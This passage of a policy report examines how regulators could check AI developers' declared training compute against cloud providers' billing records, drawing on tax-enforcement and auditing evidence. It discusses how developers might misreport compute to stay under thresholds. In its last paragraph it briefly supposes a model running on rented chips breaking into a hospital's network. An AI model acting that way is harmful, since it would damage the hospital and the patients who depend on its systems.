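A mid-2025 list by Epoch AI names 33 models estimated at 10^25 operations or more. Six have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so there is no obvious gap just above the European threshold of 10^25. But Epoch AI designed the list to find models above the threshold, and it mentions only a few below, such as Llama 3 70B, so it can't show whether an unusual number of models fall just below it.

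The estimates are also too rough for this purpose. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For several others, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. If models really did cluster at 9 × 10^24, errors of that size would scatter their estimates on both sides of the threshold.

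Epoch AI made a judgement call about one model, Inflection-2.5. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because it performed better than an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it.

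There is even less evidence at 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it is unclear whether the model exceeded the threshold. Most of the models on the list also came out before any duties took effect, when their developers had little reason to avoid a threshold.

The public data therefore neither shows bunching nor rules it out. Better data might show bunching, but it would look the same whether developers had lied or had trained smaller models. Cloud records could help distinguish the two cases.

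### Fewer published figures

Developers now publish less about their compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because 55 of the 100 questions were new.

Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine questions about compute. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute, and suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage.

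Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders could use those numbers to calculate compute themselves and check it against what a developer reports. Withholding them isn't evidence of misreporting, but it means that a false report to a regulator would not contradict any public number.

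### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek did publish a figure, and people argued about it even though it may be correct. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The following month, as DeepSeek's models became popular, investors took this as a sign that AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

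Critics said the number was misleading. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said, without offering public evidence, that he understood DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because of American export controls.

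DeepSeek's defenders could point out that the report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. The claimed hours are also plausible because, given V3's size and training data, they imply that the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. The hourly price is ordinary too. Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $3.00 for such estimates, which would put the cost of the claimed hours at $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

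The two sides were mostly describing different quantities. DeepSeek gave the cost of training one model at rental prices, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the whole company had spent on hardware. The two can differ greatly. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, but only $2 million of that went to the final pre-training run.

Wang's allegation instead concerned whether DeepSeek had chips it wasn't supposed to have. A cloud bill could have tested the claim about hours, but DeepSeek used its own cluster.

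### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose a developer saves 10 million, in dollars or euros, by staying below a threshold. This figure is invented, but the fines in the table are the legal maximums. The last column assumes a caught developer also loses the 10 million, because it has to carry out all the duties it skipped.

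| Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed | Chance needed if the developer also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | No chance is high enough | 91% |
| €15 million (EU, turnover up to €500 million) | 67% | 40% |
| €300 million (EU, turnover of €10 billion) | 3.3% | 3.2% |

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the authority would catch 5% of false reports without cloud records and 50% with them. The company with a turnover of €10 billion would be deterred with or without the records. The smaller European company would be deterred only with the records, and only if it also had to give up what it gained by misreporting. In California, one maximum fine wouldn't be enough even with the records, though a state could fine a company for several violations.

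Companies also risk lawsuits, lost contracts and damage to their reputation, so the fines understate the penalty. On the other hand, authorities rarely impose the maximum fine. Cloud records also won't raise the chance of detection equally for every kind of false report, because they can show that a cluster was left out but help little in detecting a utilisation figure chosen to suit the developer.

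### Evidence from tax

Tax authorities have long compared what people report with what employers and banks report about them. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates how much income taxpayers misreport, using random audits and adjustments for what the auditors miss. Its estimates for 2014 to 2016 were:

| Reporting by others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reporting, with tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
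| Substantial reporting | Interest, pensions | 6% |
| Some reporting | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or none | Sole traders' profits, rents | 55% |

Capital gains may be the closest tax comparison to reported training compute. For many years, American brokers reported the price at which a customer sold shares but not the price the customer had paid, so the tax authority couldn't calculate the gain from the brokers' reports alone. A cloud provider that reports chip-hours but not utilisation leaves a similar gap, because training compute depends on both. Wages are a poor comparison because employers withhold tax from them, and compute has no equivalent of withholding.

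These categories also contain different kinds of people, and sole traders might be less honest than employees for other reasons. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) had better data, from a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, of whom the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half. In the working-paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

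Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes evaded tax on roughly 2% of their income. Nearly nine-tenths of the evaded income was in the 5% that no third party reported. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, concludes that low evasion has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat.

The following year, the authority sent letters threatening audits to randomly chosen taxpayers. According to the 2010 working paper, these taxpayers then reported more of the income that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit. This supports Becker's condition, at least for individuals. The experiment is weaker evidence on third-party reporting itself, because it randomised audits and letters but not which income third parties reported.

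*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from Ecuador, where the tax authority told firms that their reported revenue was lower than other records indicated. Firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, and matched the authority's number if the notice gave one. But for every extra dollar of revenue they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which the authority couldn't check as easily. As a result, it collected very little additional tax.

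A developer could respond in the same way. Suppose it claims to have used 40 million accelerator-hours, and the regulator produces a bill for 56 million. The developer could accept the correction and attribute the other 16 million hours to failed experiments, which would leave its reported training compute unchanged.

Comparing two records can also expose misreporting in the chip trade. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although a mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling.

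The tax evidence supports using cloud records as a check where they measure the same thing as the developer's report, which is mainly the number of hours. Unlike an employer, who reports the exact wage that the employee has to declare, a cloud provider can't report the exact compute that went into a model. The percentages from the tax evidence also don't apply to developers, because millions of taxpayers file returns, whereas only a few dozen companies train models near the thresholds, and those companies can afford good lawyers.

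### Can the cloud provider be trusted?

Third-party reports work best when the third party has no stake in the result, but cloud providers often have one. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has also invested in Anthropic. If a regulator delayed a developer's model, the provider could lose money both as an investor and as a supplier.

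Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such relationships had already drawn attention from competition authorities in the US and the UK. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on three of these partnerships in January 2025. The report found that the cloud companies had acquired rights to equity and revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

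A provider can also depend on a customer without owning any of it. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A provider in that position would think carefully before reporting its customer to a regulator.

Falsifying the bill would be difficult. To clear the imagined developer, the provider would have to reduce 56 million hours to fewer than 28 million. At $2 an hour, it would be hiding more than $56 million of revenue from its accountants and auditors. The hours are easier to change if the customer pays a fixed fee or uses computing credits that came with an investment.

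The provider is more likely to help the developer in subtle ways. It could accept the developer's explanation of what the chips were doing, assume a low utilisation, or delete detailed measurements early. None of this requires an explicit agreement. Ansari points out that nobody has tested how accurate and complete cloud providers' reports would be if someone were trying to deceive the regulator.

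Some providers have the opposite motive. Google sells capacity to Anthropic but also competes with it, and might be happy to see a rival's release delayed. A large provider caught lying could also lose government contracts and thousands of other customers. The risk of collusion is probably greatest with a small provider that has one dominant customer.

### Employees and auditors

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that large employers rarely conspire with their staff to evade tax because too many people would know. Any one of them could report the scheme out of anger, conscience or hope of a reward. The same applies to misreporting the compute used in a large training run. Engineers, accountants and managers at both the developer and the cloud provider would see parts of the record, and any of them who resigned or were dismissed could reveal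 that it was false.

People who could expose misreporting need protection from retaliation. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes an accountant who notices a missing invoice and anyone at the cloud provider. The law also applies only to frontier developers, so an employee's protection could depend on whether the company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is the fact in dispute. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

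Employees who speak up can still lose money. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested equity under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers in large cases 10% to 30% of the money it collects. California's SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its $1 million fine would be $300,000, less than many senior AI engineers earn in a year.

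An outside auditor doesn't have to wait for someone to come forward, but is usually paid by the company it audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether this affects what auditors report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher.

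The researchers changed the system for a random group of factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and having other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Measuring smoke is easier than reconstructing a training run, so an AI auditor would be more likely to make honest mistakes. But the result suggests that an auditor's incentives matter a lot, and under the White House accord of September 2026, each company hires its own auditor.

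## What would a workable cross-check require, and what would it cost?

A developer and its cloud provider can both report how many accelerator-hours the developer used. A workable scheme would collect this number from both. The authority would then test whether the training compute the developer reported is plausible for that many hours.

### What each side would file

The duty to declare a training run should depend on the chip-hours it used rather than its operations. If developers had to declare only runs above 10^26 operations, one that claimed 6 × 10^25 would file nothing, and the authority would have no figure to check. Legislators could instead require a declaration for any run that used at least 28 million H100-hours, which is enough to reach 10^26 operations at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Other chips and number formats would need equivalent thresholds, and the thresholds would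 have to be lower to catch runs split among several providers.

The declaration would include:

- the start and end dates
- each site and cluster, and the cloud provider that supplied it (or the developer itself)
- the type of accelerator and the number format
- the accelerator-hours on each cluster
- the total number of operations, how the developer counted them, and the utilisation it measured.

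After the run, each cloud provider would use its bills to confirm the hours on those clusters and dates. It would report directly to the authority without seeing the developer's compute figure, because it might adjust its answer to match and may also be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic. Reporting after the run avoids a weakness of the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, which would have had providers report forecasts.

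Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that providers can convert the chip-hours they bill into total operations, but for that they need to know the utilisation. The authority can instead run the calculation in reverse, to find the utilisation that the developer's figure implies:

implied utilisation = declared operations ÷ (confirmed hours × operations per hour at peak)

Suppose the provider confirms 50 million H100-hours, roughly what 23,000 chips use in 90 days. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.78 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the developer declares 6 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 34%, within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. A declaration of 3 × 10^25 would imply only 17%, so the authority would ask for an explanation.

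The implied utilisation can also be too high. If the provider confirmed only 25 million chip-hours for the run declared at 6 × 10^25, the chips would have had to run at 67% of peak. The developer may have used other chips that it didn't declare, or reported the wrong number format for its training.

A typical utilisation figure doesn't prove that the declaration is true. A run of 50 million hours crosses 10^26 operations if the chips run at just over 56% of their peak, which is also typical. The authority should therefore look more closely at any developer that declares a total below the threshold but would exceed it at 60% utilisation. For H100s with 16-bit numbers, that means any run of more than about 47 million hours. The developer that declared 6 × 10^25 would have to show how it measured its 34%.

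### Innocent explanations for a low figure

A result of 17% should lead to a question rather than a penalty, because Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training in its own estimates and an honest developer could easily get this result. The table lists the most likely explanations and the evidence that could confirm or rule out each one.

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chips stood idle during delays or repairs | The provider's power readings and fault records |
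| Much of the run was reinforcement learning | Logs of the tokens generated and the tokens trained on |
| Some hours went to failed runs or other models | Dated job logs and checkpoints from that work |
| The developer recomputed activations and left this out of its total | The settings in the training code, compared with performance counters |
| The developer sublet some of the chips | The contract, the payments and the subtenant's own confirmation |
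| The software or network was slow | A short repeat of the job on the same kind of cluster |
| The authority assumed the wrong number format | The training code, or counters that record the format |

Idle time alone could account for the gap. If the chips ran at 34% for 25 million hours and were idle for the other 25 million, the average would be 17%.

Recomputation can also have a large effect. Full recomputation normally adds a third to the operations that chips perform. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputation alone would not normally explain a gap that large, so an authority that saw it should ask what else the chips did.

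The provider can confirm that chips were idle, but the developer holds most of the other evidence and could edit it. To make this harder, the developer could send the authority a hash of its job logs each month, which would reveal nothing about their contents. If the authority later asked for the logs, it could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. A developer could still write false logs from the start, but it would have to plan the deception months before anyone asked a question.

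### Three ways to use cloud providers' records

Cloud providers could report on all large customers routinely, or only when they suspect a violation. Alternatively, they could submit to audits of the computing capacity they supply.

The simplest option is routine reporting, in which every provider above a certain size would list its large customers and the compute hours each used, whether or not they had declared a training run. The authority could then find developers that had declared nothing or had left out a cluster.

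Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could protect customers' privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would reveal much less, but a provider that sees only its own customer's compute hours has little basis for suspicion. The authority would have to tell the provider what the developer had declared. A provider with a stake in its customer could also ignore signs of a violation.

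Avellar and Grunewald proposed "compute provisioning audits" in August 2026. These would have four steps:

1. The cloud provider collects its cluster allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, linked to each customer's identifier. It adds measurements of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. It multiplies peak rate, utilisation, active seconds and number of accelerators to estimate each customer's operations. If it can't measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or uses power readings.
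3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the total against the billed accelerator-hours.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits to enforce possible limits on how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell, not to check developers' reports. They describe the access the audits require as "relatively invasive". They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning the audits give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated company could evade them. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not on tests.

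The cloud provider performs all four steps, so the method is closer to a detailed report than to an audit. An outside auditor would still need to trace a sample of the totals back to the original logs and bills. The default utilisation is a bigger problem, because a provider that assumed 34% for the 50 million hours would calculate 6 × 10^25 operations whatever the chips' actual utilisation. A developer's reported figure of 6 × 10^25 would then match, even if its chips had run at 58% and performed more than 10^26 operations.

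| Design | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports from all large providers | Undeclared runs and missing clusters | A false utilisation figure within the normal range | The hours of every large customer, including those that train nothing |
| Reports only on suspicion | Conflicts that a provider notices and chooses to report | Most split runs, and anything the provider overlooks | Details of the suspected customers only |
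| Audits of provisioned compute | Missing hours, and false utilisation figures if the provider measured utilisation | False utilisation figures if the provider assumed a default | Totals and supporting records for each audited customer |

None of them covers chips that the developer owns, unless the law treats internal supply as a sale. It may be most practical to have providers report hours routinely and to audit only the developers whose figures look questionable. The authority would then see detailed measurements for a few companies and a short list of numbers for the rest.

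### What usage records give away

A rival that saw a developer's chip-hours could estimate when its next model was coming. If the developer kept 23,000 chips busy for 90 days and then stopped, a new model would probably follow within months. The rival could also work out roughly how much the developer spent and how fast it is growing, and could tell from the sites which suppliers it depends on. More detailed measurements would reveal more, and Heim and colleagues warn that some data about the chips' activity could expose details of the customer's own data.

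Egan and Heim argued that oversight wouldn't sacrifice privacy because providers already have their customers' usage information. But customers gave providers that information to do business with them, and a government database of all large customers would be a much more attractive target for spies. However, Heim and colleagues found that providers already share customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, and even to promote their services. The authority could also limit the damage from a leak by collecting quarterly rather than daily totals and by asking for measurements only when it has a question.

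### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act limits what cloud providers may tell the government about their customers, but it makes an exception when the customer consents. A developer could give consent when it files its declaration. It can also hand over its own copies of the bills at any time, because the Act doesn't restrict customers. Consent at filing wouldn't help with a developer that files nothing, so routine reports on all large customers would probably need a new law.

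Providers have also promised their customers to limit what they disclose. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that Amazon discloses customer content only with consent or when the law requires it. Microsoft responds only to valid legal process. A clear legal duty to report hours would fit both policies.

Lu's main concern is the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a customer had dialled. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way, while still protecting encrypted models and training data. But in 2018, the Court declined to extend the doctrine to records of a phone's location.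 A developer might argue that second-by-second measurements of its chips are more like location records than dialled numbers, though that would be harder to argue for a quarterly total of hours.

If the law forces a provider to search its customers' data, the provider could count as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to its searches. Lu compares this with the rules on child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online services to report such images if they find them but doesn't require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that services that search voluntarily are not government agents. A provider can confirm a customer's hours without looking at the customer's data.

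The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are lenient about commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a report of when a training run took place and how much compute it used would probably meet this standard. A provider's opinion about whether a model could help malicious users might not. A law that forced providers to write decryption tools would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. The closest precedent is the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, which ended before the courts settled the issue.

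This is one law student's analysis of questions that courts have mostly not decided. If it is right, reports on suspicion could be easier to challenge than routine reports, even though they reveal less, because they require the provider to make a judgement. Legislators could avoid this by defining suspicion as a numerical mismatch, such as a customer using more hours than it declared. Lu acknowledges that regulators would learn less about the risks they care about if reports were limited to objective measurements.

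### European trade secrets and personal data

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which would normally include its compute usage. A developer couldn't use the directive to withhold compute hours that a reporting law required, because it leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose information to public authorities. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives, though developers may still worry about leaks.

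The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. This includes the names, email addresses and internet addresses of the engineers who logged in, but not a company's total accelerator-hours. A scheme that collects only company names and hours would therefore raise few problems under the GDPR, though checking the identities of the people behind an account would raise more.

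Reports to a foreign government are harder to justify. The GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American reporting rule wouldn't qualify. The EU's Court of Justice has also struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report European customers to the customers' own governments, which would then share some of the information with the US government. This would require a treaty or similar arrangement with each allied country.

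### Checking without seeing everything

The usual technical reply to these objections is confidential computing, which hides a job's code and data from the cloud provider. In principle, a developer could use certificates the hardware issues to prove how many operations a run took without showing anyone the model.

Companies already sell a version of this for running finished models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's service publishes a verifiable policy that specifies the approved versions of the model and its software. Training is harder because it uses thousands of chips at once. Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't yet support jobs that use several chips, although Nvidia had said a future generation would. Even if that has since changed, someone would still need to show that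 it works on a cluster of 23,000 chips.

The set of certificates would also have to be complete, since a developer could otherwise show only those that support its figure. Baker and colleagues propose recording the chip-hours behind each certificate, so that a developer could account for all its hours only by disclosing every certificate. An authority that already had the cloud provider's total would know how many hours the certificates should add up to.

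Confidential computing can also make oversight harder. If the provider can't see inside the machines, it may lose some of the measurements it needs to classify jobs or estimate utilisation. It would still know how many hours the customer rented the machines, because it has to bill for them.

Using an accredited auditor would be simpler and could start sooner. The auditor would examine the bills, logs and utilisation measurements, and tell the authority only whether the declaration was accurate. The confidential material would stay out of government databases, but one more company would have access to it. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting export auditors. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that whoever builds such a system should assign the auditors at random and pay them from a central fund.

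### The cost of running the scheme

Avellar and Grunewald weighed costs only qualitatively when they chose their methods, so they give no price for an audit. A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that the workload would be manageable. Suppose the authority receives 100 declarations a year, spends 40 hours matching each one with the provider's records, and then spends 500 hours investigating each of ten in detail. That comes to 9,000 hours a year, or the work of about five full-time employees.

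The cost to companies also looks small next to the cost of training. At $2 an hour, 50 million H100-hours cost $100 million. If record-keeping and an outside audit cost $500,000, they would add 0.5%. Smaller cloud companies could bear a heavier burden, particularly if they had to install new measuring software. Heim and colleagues worry that such requirements could keep smaller companies out of the market and give the largest ones more power. Requiring only a report of billed hours avoids most of this burden, because even small providers need to count those hours for their invoices.

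Hiring five people who can read a training log may be harder than paying them, since developers want the same people and can offer far more. BIS is also short of resources, and Avellar and Grunewald say the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap. They suggest an online platform on which language models review much of the paperwork. Software could match declared hours with confirmed ones, but a person would still have to judge whether a developer's explanation for 17% was believable.

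### Providers beyond the authority's reach

An American authority can't easily compel a cloud company in Norway that has no American business to confirm how many computing hours a customer used. A provider's nationality matters more than where its data centers are. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities with valid legal process can demand data that American providers store abroad, although complying may conflict with local law.

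The simplest way to reach a foreign provider may be through the developer. A law could require any developer in its jurisdiction to get a signed confirmation of hours from every provider it uses and to include this duty in its contracts, so the developer could use only providers that agree. This wouldn't reveal a provider that the developer failed to mention, and it wouldn't work for a foreign developer unless it wanted to sell its model in the country that made the law.

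The United States also has influence over foreign data centres because they need its chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* notes that the 2025 deals to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. Washington could make confirming hours a condition of future deals.

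The remote-access rule of November 2026 is already forcing foreign operators to learn more about their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information. Jones Day adds that suppliers must warn buyers about the licence requirement even when the sale needs no licence. Operators that rewrite their contracts for this rule could add a clause on confirming hours at little extra cost.

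Heim and colleagues discuss a more forceful option, in which only countries that join a common oversight scheme would get unrestricted access to the best chips. They compare it to international rules against money laundering, under which a country's access to the American banking system depends on compliance. They warn that it could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies remain ahead in chipmaking. Some governments might refuse to join and attract developers by offering less oversight. Others might distrust any scheme that passes information to American or Chinese authorities, because of both governments' surveillance powers.

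### If thresholds matter less

All of this effort could go into checking a number that is becoming less important, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 50 million H100-hours to train today would take 12.5 million in two years, and its developer would no longer have to file a declaration. Egan and Heim want governments to reassess the threshold regularly for this reason. But no threshold would catch everything, since Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

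But usage records can be useful without a threshold. Heim and colleagues expect them to help governments follow national trends in computing and trace responsibility for incidents. The records also cover chips that run finished models, so they can indicate how widely a developer has deployed a model, which training compute can't show. If a government decided which models to regulate by testing their capabilities, it could use the records to find developers that had trained a large model without offering it for testing.

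If a model running on rented chips broke into a hospital's network, investigators would want to know who rented the machines, for how long, and whether the same customer had others. The provider could answer these questions from its billing records, if it had kept them, regardless of whether the model took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train.
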